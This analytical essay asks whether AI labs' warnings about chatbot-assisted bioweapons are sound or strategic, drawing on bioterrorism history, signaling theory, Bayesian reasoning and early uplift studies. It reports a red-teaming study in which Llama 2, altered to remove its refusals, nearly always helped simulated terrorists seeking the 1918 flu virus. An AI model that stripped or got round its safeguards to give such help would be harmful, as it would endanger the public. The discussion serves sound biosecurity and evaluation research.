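In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The report said that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, endorsed the forecast within a month.

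The deadline passed and terrorists had not killed large numbers of people with either kind of weapon. The "unless" in the forecast does little to explain why no such attack happened, because by the commissioners' own account the government had not acted. The WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), a report card on the government's progress, gave it an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack and said the risk had continued to grow.

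The forecast might count as correct under a loose definition of an attack. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said it depended on a government estimate in which an attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. The letters containing ricin, a plant poison, sent to President Obama in 2013 nearly meet that standard, though they killed nobody. But the report card warned of an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". A forecast that a poisoned letter could fulfil is no reason to expect mass deaths. Graham replied that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but had cost billions of dollars.

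The commissioners based their forecast on evidence that terrorists wanted such weapons and on the spread of the technology. Their weakest argument was about terrorists' ability to make and use them. They wrote that al-Qaeda could already develop and use biological weapons, but in the next sentence they wrote that it would acquire the ability if it recruited skilled scientists, implying that it did not yet have it.

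Talent told reporters that the commission was trying to "raise a visibility" of the danger among policymakers and the public, as Kelemen (2008) reported for NPR. Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism, answered that it was "time to retire the fear card". The commissioners wanted attention for their warning, but they also seem to have believed it.

The commission's estimate was probably much too high, although a forecast of "more likely than not" can also fail through bad luck. A 50 per cent chance over five years works out at about 13 per cent a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of getting from December 2008 to late 2026 without an attack would have been only about 8 per cent.

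### Leitenberg's critique

In January 2005 Bill Frist, a surgeon who was then the Republican leader in the Senate, predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, quoted that prediction on the first page of *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College. He argued that the risk of terrorists using biological agents had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. According to his *Bioterrorism, hyped* (2006), the United States had spent at least $33 billion on the threat from 2002 to early 2006.

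He often relied on simple arithmetic. One database of incidents recorded only one death from biological or chemical terrorism in the United States in the twentieth century. Some analysts had reached more alarming totals by counting hoaxes. Officials had said for years that the number of countries with biological weapons programmes was growing, but the government's own figures peaked at 13 in 2001 and then fell by a quarter to a third.

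Leitenberg also looked at exercises in which officials rehearsed their response to an attack. Dark Winter, held in June 2001, assumed that each smallpox patient would infect ten other people, but he put the historical average at three. At ten, one case leads to 100,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with 243 at three. Whatever the players did, they had almost no chance of containing the outbreak.

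People kept repeating some false claims after specialists had disproved them. In 2003 British police arrested a group in London on suspicion of making ricin. Government scientists found none, but a colleague who misunderstood their results told the police and the press that there were traces of it. Two years later a United Nations group was still telling the Security Council that al-Qaeda's associates in Britain had come close to an attack.

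The hardest part of Leitenberg's charge to prove is that people exaggerated "deliberately". He says some admitted exaggerating and defended it, because they thought the government would not otherwise pay for preparations. This would be strategic alarm for a public purpose, with no company involved. But he names none of these people in his conclusion, so it is hard to judge how common they were.

He thought the exaggeration itself was dangerous. In his account, al-Qaeda's leaders became interested in biological weapons because American officials kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum Shinrikyo's failures led the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, to decide instead that the Americans had talked up these weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

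Leitenberg wanted more of the money spent on pandemic influenza, and he more readily believed alarming forecasts about it. He quoted estimates of hundreds of millions of deaths, but the 2009 flu pandemic was far milder. Covid-19 later killed millions, which supports his view that pandemics deserved more attention, though scientists still disagree about whether that virus came from an animal market or a laboratory accident.

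His judgment of terrorists has held up better than Frist's. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, written 25 years after Aum's attempts, Leitenberg (2018) called the current threat "very low". He named the anthrax letters as the one outstanding exception to terrorists' record of failure.

### Dangers that governments missed

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, but secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Western governments learned how large it was only between 1989 and 1992, partly from defectors.

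They had received a clue ten years earlier, in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city to trace the victims. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

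The alarming explanation was therefore correct, and the government that offered a reassuring one had something to hide. But we can learn little about what terrorists can do from a state with thousands of scientists and its own factories. Leitenberg knew of no case in which a state had helped a terrorist group obtain biological weapons.

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters carried Islamist slogans, but the Justice Department says investigators concluded, after more than 10,000 interviews, that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. They traced the spores to a batch he had created and maintained, according to the official summary quoted by the Harvard National Security Journal (2010).

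No court tested this conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, though, the attack that did most to make Americans fear bioterrorism came from inside their own country's biodefence programme.

Leitenberg pointed out in 2005, before the FBI named Ivins, that what the letters showed depended on who had sent them. A specialist with the right laboratory, materials and training could carry out such an attack without a chatbot, but his success did not show that al-Qaeda could do the same.

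### Why money and scientists were not enough for Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo already had the kind of recruits that the Graham-Talent commission feared al-Qaeda would find. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its senior members included a medical doctor and Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work and had studied virology as a postgraduate. (Sources disagree about whether he had a doctorate.)

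In the early 1990s the cult tried to make anthrax and botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce. Former members' accounts suggest that the cult made about 450 tons of liquid meant to contain the toxin. Mice given the liquid stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult still sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody noticed.

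Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. If it had, it would still have struggled to grow the bacteria, avoid infecting its own members and spread the product effectively, and solving one of these problems would not have solved the others.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, led a team that interviewed the cult's former leaders. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that making a chemical weapon is largely a matter of following a recipe, if you have the right training, but that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Endo's experience was with viruses. The cult's leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and more than once they shut down their work for fear of a police raid. Endo had already learned from the mice that his liquid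 was worthless, so a chatbot that told him this would have added nothing new.

Al-Qaeda made less progress. According to Leitenberg's 2018 review, the man it put in charge of biological weapons had a bachelor's degree and had worked as a medical technician, testing blood and urine. The group never had a dangerous strain of anthrax.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. Danzig was more worried. His team's report, which the think tank CNAS (2011) published, compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a player may survive several pulls of the trigger before reaching a loaded chamber. Danzig had long campaigned for stronger defences against bioterrorism, and Leitenberg had criticised his attack scenarios as unrealistic. Still, Danzig had a point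 that incompetence contributed a lot to Aum's failure. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, also thinks that the cult's incompetence mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University thinks that even competent people would find it very hard to make biological weapons. She applies this view to AI in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, writing that since the 1980s people have expected one technology after another to let the unskilled make such weapons, and that they keep underestimating how much tacit knowledge matters.

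Her best example comes from the Soviet programme. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory employed professionals and had a superpower's support, but it took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

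In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of. A team has knowledge that no single member has, and loses it when the team breaks up. The way an organisation divides its work can help people learn or prevent them from learning. A secret group is at a disadvantage in all these respects, because it usually starts with little expertise and has to keep its members apart to avoid detection.

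Kathleen Vogel, another biosecurity specialist, makes a related argument in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She says that threat assessments pay too much attention to materials and published methods, and too little to the people and working conditions behind a result. One of her cases is an experiment, announced in 2002, in which a team built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. It alarmed many people because it looked easy to copy. The paper had three authors, but Leitenberg estimated in a 2018 review that the work involved about 20 scientists and technicians and drew on about 20 years of earlier work.

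Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI doesn't remove this obstacle. A chatbot's instructions may contain serious errors that a beginner can't recognise, and even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory. She also complains that most assessments stop at the design of a germ, although turning it into a weapon takes many more steps and different skills.

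This is the best historical argument against the labs' warnings, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Soviet factory's staff were trying to produce a military weapon in bulk, and someone who wanted to kill a few dozen people would not need to match that. Second, some of the knowledge we call tacit may be knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, and AI may be able to teach it. Unlike a printed protocol, a chatbot can answer questions when an experiment fails, and newer models can look at a photograph of the result.

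Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can put some of their practical knowledge into words, but she denies that they can put all of it, or the most important part, into words. We can't tell from history how much of it an AI system could convey, because Endo didn't have one, but researchers have begun to test this in laboratory trials.

### Who would want such a weapon?

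The practitioners Olvera interviewed said that even people with the necessary skills rarely want to use them for a biological attack, partly because a virus is so hard to control. They added that vaccinating the attacker's own side first could give the plan away. AI may also make bombs and cyberattacks easier, and biological weapons would then gain no advantage over them.

Terrorist groups also have political reasons for restraint. The Israeli terrorism researcher Yoram Schweitzer, whom Leitenberg cites, listed a group's dependence on a state, its supporters at home and abroad, and its wish to survive. A group that hopes to govern a country has a lot to lose from starting an epidemic there.

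This argument is a reason to think an attack less likely, but it applies best to attackers with conventional aims. Aum came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world, and an uncontrollable disease has no drawback for that purpose. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella to influence a local election. They made hundreds of people ill and killed nobody. Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for his struggling work on anthrax vaccines. If so, he wanted to cause fear, and a few letters were enough to do that.

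We also don't know how many people could carry out an attack but don't want to. Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. One said thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and the other said fewer than a hundred. If the higher estimate is right, the lack of attacks is due in large part to a lack of motive, and AI would add relatively little to the number of capable people. If the lower estimate is right, skill is the main barrier, and an AI system that lowered it could make a large difference.

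### What a quiet record can rule out

Few serious attempts at biological attack are on record. Leitenberg considered Aum's and al-Qaeda's the most serious by terrorist groups, and both failed. Two failures don't show that the next group will fail too, because even if each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time.

A long period without a successful attack is also weaker evidence of low risk than we might expect. Terrorists have not carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in the 36 years since Aum began trying in 1990. The table shows how likely 36 years without such an attack would be if the chance of one were the same every year. The last column assumes, for illustration, that an attack would kill a million people.

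| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 36 years without one | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 70% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 16% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 100,000 |

The second column is the chance of a quiet year raised to the power of 36. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 per cent, that gives 0.99^36, or about 0.70.

The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10 per cent, and so against the more dramatic forecasts of the 2000s, but it barely distinguishes 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should now give the higher one a 42 per cent chance of being right. Yet the higher one would mean ten times as many deaths on average. The five deaths from the anthrax letters don't show how bad a rare disaster could be.

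This doesn't show that the risk is 1 per cent. A risk of one in a thousand fits the same record slightly better, and one in a million fits better still, so people who issue warnings can't use the record's weakness as evidence for their warnings.

The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed the same, which the labs dispute. If chatbots have changed it, only the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are relevant. Even if the yearly chance of an attack had jumped to 10 per cent then, the chance of four years without one would still have been about 66 per cent.

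## What evidence would separate a sound warning from a strategic one?

No AI-assisted biological attack is known to have happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but that was likely whether the labs' warnings were right or wrong. Much of the other evidence people cite in this dispute also doesn't help tell a sound warning from a strategic one. For example, a lab would publish frightening blog posts whether it was right about the danger, honestly mistaken, or exaggerating on purpose.

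### Evidence that fits every explanation

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book the CIA published for intelligence analysts, proposed a way to deal with such evidence. He observed that analysts tend to pick the answer they already suspect and check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, because most of it would support the rival answers too. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells analysts to write every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then take one item at a time and ask how well it fits each explanation. An item that fits them all is not diagnostic, meaning it can't help analysts choose between them. For example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has.

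In Heuer's worked example, analysts had to judge whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his made-up table, Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question carries no weight, since Saddam might threaten revenge and do nothing, or promise restraint and then attack. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents does carry weight, because it would be more likely if Iraq were planning something. By this standard, the labs' letter about synthetic DNA is very weak evidence, since an executive could have signed it whatever he believed.

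Heuer also warned against ruling out deception for lack of evidence, because a competent deceiver leaves little. Before writing that there is no evidence of something, an analyst should ask whether he would expect to see any if it were happening. In 1998, India tested nuclear weapons after American agencies had reported no sign that a test was coming.

If no memo ever leaks in which an executive admits to exaggeration, that does not clear the labs. But the analysts who suspected Iraq of hiding its weapons reasoned in a similar way, and ended up with a theory that nothing could refute. We can avoid this by estimating how likely a leak would be. If a lab that was deliberately exaggerating had a 30 per cent chance of leaking such a memo within three years, then three years without one should cut the odds that it is exaggerating by 30 per cent. That is a modest change, but it means that the absence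 of a leak counts as evidence against the suspicion.

Heuer's book came out three years before the Iraq estimate, which Dhami et al. (2019) mention among the failures that led intelligence agencies to adopt structured techniques such as his. The table only organises an analyst's judgments, and Heuer did not claim that it guarantees a correct answer.

### Bayes' rule

Heuer suggested that analysts could fill each cell of the table with a probability, namely the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, uses exactly these numbers. For two explanations, A and B, it can be written in terms of odds:

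Odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a lab is nine times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, its warning turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4. The lab that gained so much from alarm that it warned almost regardless of the danger had a ratio of only 1.125, so its warning barely changed the odds. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls evidence "neutral" when the ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change.

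### Why an interested party's word says so little

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. He can convey more when the two parties want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it, but the theorem itself was correct.)

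Suppose the danger from a model lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public has no idea where. The public wants a response that matches the danger, but the lab wants one 10 points stronger. If the public believed the lab's exact figures, a lab that knew the danger was 30 would say 40. The public would learn to subtract 10, the lab would start adding 20, and soon the public could no longer use the figures to judge the danger.

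The lab can still credibly say whether the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above it. The public responds to the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A lab that knows the danger is exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so either word suits it equally. The lab does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so the public can believe it. If the lab wanted a response only 1 point above the danger, it could credibly use up to seven grades of danger. If it wanted a response 25 or more points above the danger, the public could learn nothing from what it said.

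In this example, "high" covers a range more than twice as wide as "low" does. Therefore, if a speaker leans towards alarm, his alarming statements are vaguer than his reassuring ones. A lab that wants legislation may lean towards alarm in front of Congress and towards reassurance with customers.

In *Signaling Games*, a survey of this research, Sobel (2007) explains that cheap talk conveys no information if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A job applicant who only has to say he is talented will always say so. A lab would be in the same position if it wanted the strictest possible law however harmless its models were, but such a law would also restrict its own products.

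The survey also describes ways a listener can learn more from cheap talk. Even if nobody would believe a speaker about how large two things are, they may still believe the speaker about which is larger. If a lab says its model is more dangerous for hacking than for biology, that comparison may deserve more trust than its claim about either risk alone, provided the lab gains about equally from alarm over each. A listener can also learn more from two informed speakers than from one, if neither is too biased. A biological warning that both a closed-model company and an open-weight developer endorse is better evidence than one from two closed-model companies, because those two share an interest.

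### What a costly action can show

An expensive action by a company doesn't necessarily reveal anything about it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that an employer can use education to identify able workers before hiring them only if education is less burdensome for those workers than for others, counting both money and effort. If it is equally burdensome for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

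In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else, a less productive worker would have to pay 1.5 for a raise of 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker pays only 0.75 for the same raise, so he does. The requirement separates the two groups only if it is between 1 and 2 units, because both groups would meet a lower one and neither would meet a higher one.

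Suppose a filter that blocks risky biology questions would drive away customers worth $30 million a year to a lab but improve its reputation by an amount worth $20 million. A lab that doesn't believe its own warnings would lose $10 million overall, so it wouldn't install the filter. A lab that does believe them would also value the lower chance of a disaster, perhaps at $25 million, so it would install the filter. But if the improvement in reputation were worth $40 million, both labs would install it, and the public couldn't tell from the filter whether a lab believed its warnings. The size of the sacrifice therefore matters less than whether a lab that didn't believe its warnings would have made it too.

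Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from "indices", which they can't. What an executive wrote before he had a company is closer to an index, because he can no longer change it. So Amodei's 2013 arguments are useful evidence that he sincerely fears superintelligence.

Spence was writing about people who look for a job so rarely that they have no reputation for honesty to protect, but labs issue warnings every few months. If someone kept a record of which warnings turned out to be right, a lab that exaggerated today would be less persuasive next year.

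### What silence can reveal

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theories of communication assume either that people can lie without penalty or that they can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Each assumption fits some of what labs say. A lab can call a model "dangerous" without much fear of contradiction, but if it invents a trial result, another team may expose it.

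Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied facts that buyers can check after a sale. In one example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. He knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but he may keep quiet. If he says a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to tell the whole truth, even if he has no competitors.

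Milgrom reached a similar result for what he called persuasion games, such as a salesman dealing with a customer, or a regulated firm choosing which data to show its regulator. The regulator should assume that anything the firm holds back is very unfavourable to the firm. But this works only if the regulator can tell that the firm is holding something back. Similarly, outsiders can draw conclusions from a lab's silence about a trial's result only if they know the lab ran the trial.

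The claim must also be precise enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can test because "best" has no clear meaning. The statement that a model "poses a serious biological risk" has the same weakness, whereas researchers can check a statement that 30 of 100 novices completed a task with the model, compared with five in the control group.

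Sobel points out that full disclosure depends on agreement about which facts are favourable, as when apple buyers all want more apples and the seller knows it. Which facts favour a lab depends on what it is trying to achieve. If it won't publish a trial it is known to have run, readers should suspect that the trial found little danger when the lab is asking for a law, and substantial danger when it is assuring customers that its product is safe. If they can't tell which finding the lab would prefer, its silence shows that it isn't being open but doesn't indicate how large the danger is.

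Proving danger is also easier than proving safety. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove her skill by playing well but can't prove she lacks it by playing badly, because she might be doing so on purpose. Similarly, a test can show that a model helps novices with a task, but a poor result may only mean that the testers used the model badly. So a lab that claims to have found a danger should be able to produce better evidence than one that claims to have found none.

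### An illustrative calculation

Conduct and measurement are evidence on different questions. In an example with invented numbers, a reader with no opinion about a lab's warning assigns a probability of one third to each of three explanations: the warning is sound, the lab is sincerely mistaken, or the lab is raising alarm for strategic reasons. The lab then publishes its own trial, which finds no clear uplift.

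The reader has to estimate how likely the lab was to find no effect and publish that result under each explanation. He chooses 0.6 for a sound assessment, since an honest lab would publish and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. He chooses 0.4 for a sincere error. The trial would then be even more likely to find nothing, but a lab convinced of the danger might decide that the trial was flawed and not publish it. He chooses 0.1 for strategic alarm, because a lab that wanted to frighten people would usually withhold such a result. The starting odds of 1 to 1 to 1 become 6 to 4 to 1.

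An outside team then runs a larger trial and finds real uplift. The reader thinks this result had a 0.7 chance if the warning was sound and a 0.1 chance under either of the other readings. The odds become 42 to 4 to 1. The bottom row shows the odds he should hold if the team had found no uplift.

| What the reader has seen | Sound assessment | Sincere error | Strategic alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
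| The lab publishes a trial with no clear uplift | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| An outside trial then finds real uplift | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| An outside trial finds no uplift instead | 29% | 57% | 14% |

The lab's decision to publish made deliberate exaggeration look much less likely, because a lab's conduct is evidence of whether it believes its warning. Publishing did little to show whether the warning was correct. Only outside measurement can show that, and the outside trial settled most of the question. Whatever the trial found, a sincere error remained four times as likely as strategic alarm, because an honest mistake and a deliberate exaggeration lead to the same results in an outside lab.

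Heuer advised analysts to check how far a conclusion depends on a few doubtful judgments. The most doubtful one here is that a lab with a sound warning was more likely to publish a null result than a lab in honest error. Even with those two probabilities swapped, if the outside trial finds uplift, there is still an 80 per cent chance that the warning is sound, a 17 per cent chance that it is an honest error and a 3 per cent chance that it is strategic.

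The calculation also treats the two trials as independent evidence. If the outside team had used the lab's own questions and scoring, a mistake in the questions would affect both trials, and the reader would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A lab can't always publish everything it knows, since the full record of a successful trial might include answers or methods that would help an attacker. This weakens Grossman's argument, because a lab with strong evidence and a lab with none can give the same reason for not publishing.

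However, a lab can withhold the methods and still publish how many people took part in its study, what the control group used and how many people in each group succeeded. Those details don't teach anyone to make a weapon. They might encourage somebody to try, much as American officials' talk of how easy such weapons were to make attracted al-Qaeda to them, in Leitenberg's account. But a lab that has issued a public warning has already taken that risk. If it then refuses to publish even these details, readers have reason to be suspicious.

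To have its methods checked, the lab could give vetted biologists and statisticians the full record and let them publish a judgment. A security clearance alone isn't enough. Americans were cleared to read Curveball's reports but couldn't question him. Reviewers of a lab's trial would need the raw results, not the lab's summary, and a list of every relevant trial the lab had begun, including those it never finished. If the lab had to register each trial with them before starting it, it couldn't quietly drop the disappointing ones. That would meet Milgrom's condition that outsiders can detect withholding.

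The strength of an endorsement as evidence depends on who chooses the reviewers. If reviewers would endorse a correct claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent of the time, their endorsement triples the odds that the claim is correct. If the lab picks friendly reviewers who would still endorse a correct claim 90 per cent of the time but a false one 70 per cent of the time, their endorsement raises the odds by less than a third. The lab should also have no power to stop reviewers from publishing a disagreement.

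Even then, the public has to trust the reviewers instead of the lab. Few people have the right expertise, and some of them depend on biosecurity funding, which may be easier to get when people are frightened. A panel would be more convincing if it included a known sceptic, such as a specialist who thinks most novices will fail for lack of tacit knowledge, whatever a chatbot tells them.

### Eight tests

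Publishing null results matters because a lab that runs enough trials will eventually find uplift by chance. If each trial has a 5 per cent chance of showing an effect that isn't there, a lab that runs five has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and it could publish only the trial that produced it.

Forecasts are most useful when they concern events frequent enough to check, such as trial results, rather than rare attacks. If a lab gives an 80 per cent chance that a particular trial will find uplift by a stated date, and its critics give 20 per cent, the result will shift the odds by a factor of four towards whichever side forecast it better.

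Heuer also suggested noting how easily someone could fake each item of evidence, so the table includes ways to fake them. Most of the tests also apply to the accusers. A critic who calls every warning a marketing stunt should be able to say what result would change his mind.

| Test | What a yes would show | What a no would show | How a lab could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do controlled studies find uplift, and do other teams get the same result? | The danger is more likely to be real, at least for the people and tasks in the studies | The warning is probably too strong for those models, if the studies were large enough to detect an effect | Choose an easy task or give the control group poor resources |
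| Does the lab publish null results? | It is probably sincere, since they weaken its case for alarm | It may be selecting its evidence, if outsiders know that it ran such trials | Publish an unimportant null result and hide an important one |
| Does the lab make dated forecasts that come true? | Its judgment deserves more trust | It overestimates the danger, or avoids forecasts that people could check | Make many vague forecasts and mention only the successes |
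| Can outsiders examine the models without safeguards, and the full results? | Others can find out whether the lab is right | The public depends on the lab's word | Pick friendly reviewers or give them too little time |
| Does the lab bear costs that a cynical company would avoid? | It probably believes the warning, though the warning may still be wrong | It may not believe its warning, or competitors may leave it little room to act | Advertise sacrifices that it would have made anyway |
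| Do its private statements match its public ones? | It is probably sincere | Calmer private statements suggest strategic alarm, and more worried ones suggest that it is playing the danger down | Write internal messages with leaks and lawsuits in mind |
| Would the law it wants reduce the danger it describes? | The request makes sense if the danger is real, though it may still suit the lab | It may want the law for another reason, especially if the law mainly burdens rivals | Attach a useful safety measure to a self-serving rule |
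| Has it said what would make it withdraw the warning? | Others can hold it to those conditions | It can explain away any reassuring result | Set conditions that no evidence could meet |

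## Was the first wave of warnings backed by evidence?

When AI executives and biosecurity researchers began warning about chatbots and biology in 2023, nobody had published a controlled study of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The first two appeared in January 2024, and neither found a clear effect. The studies from 2023 and 2024 can help us judge whether the people who raised the alarm had good grounds for it at the time. They can't show what a 2026 model can do, because they tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which developers have since replaced several times.

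### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He brought a dozen test tubes containing the ingredients of a possible pandemic, and a chatbot had given him the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

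The box was an effective prop but weak evidence. Casagrande could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner can't. The tubes didn't show whether he could have found the same recipe in a library. The ingredients were dangerous only if someone assembled them correctly, which takes the kind of laboratory skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed biological risks, so he stood to gain if officials took the subject seriously. But Gryphon also took part in both of the controlled studies of January 2024, according to Peppin and colleagues, and their results gave his warning little support. (Deloitte bought the firm that April, and a year later the Brookings Institution (2025) listed him as a managing director at Deloitte Consulting.)

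### Two studies with no internet-only group

The most cited early study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and answered questions about how a person might obtain them. Nobody did any laboratory work. According to the abstract, chatbots would make such viruses "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

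The rest of the paper is more careful and includes caveats missing from the abstract. It acknowledges that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic if an ordinary person tried to use it, that the chatbots missed an essential requirement for one of the viruses, and that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. The methods section describes the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments.

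That October some of the same researchers tested open-weight models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play terrorists who were open about their plans. The participants spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, to which most people now have some immunity. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Meta's own version almost always refused. The other, which outside developers had altered for about $200 to answer anything, nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close.

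This comparison is good evidence that a developer's safeguards don't last once strangers have a copy of the model. But it didn't test whether the altered model was more useful than a search engine, because every participant had the two chatbots and could also search the web.

Without a control group, we can't tell whether the chatbot helped people or got in their way. Critics usually complain that the missing group makes the chatbot's help look bigger than it was, but people with only a search engine might have found more, since Gopal and colleagues noticed that false statements and invented references wasted a lot of their participants' time. The MIT students could also use search engines on their own devices and had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so some of what they found may not have come from GPT-4 or the other chatbots.

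### The audit

In early November 2023 a writer who uses the name 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a long attack on this research. 1a3orn (2023) checked the sources for the biological claims in one policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with open weights, partly because of biological weapons.

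In the audit, 1a3orn checked whether each source showed that a chatbot tells people things they couldn't easily learn elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making these weapons. The second point matters because a chatbot can't do much for someone who lacks materials or laboratory skill. 1a3orn thought that no source showed both.

One citation was to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for the model's ability to re-engineer harmful compounds. OpenAI had said that information about the compounds was publicly available online. Another was to Sandbrink, who described ways chatbots might help but left open whether they taught dangerous subjects any better than search engines did. His paper cited the MIT exercise, and the policy paper cited it twice. The Center for AI Safety and a group called Helena had also cited it. Most of this research led back to that one-hour classroom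 exercise, which a legislator would not have learned from counting the footnotes.

1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of the evidence. In 2023 the company wrote that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". But Anthropic published no data, and it did not say whether anyone had spent 150 hours looking for the same information with a search engine. The policy paper also cited Amodei's Senate testimony from that summer, in which he repeated the finding and added a forecast.

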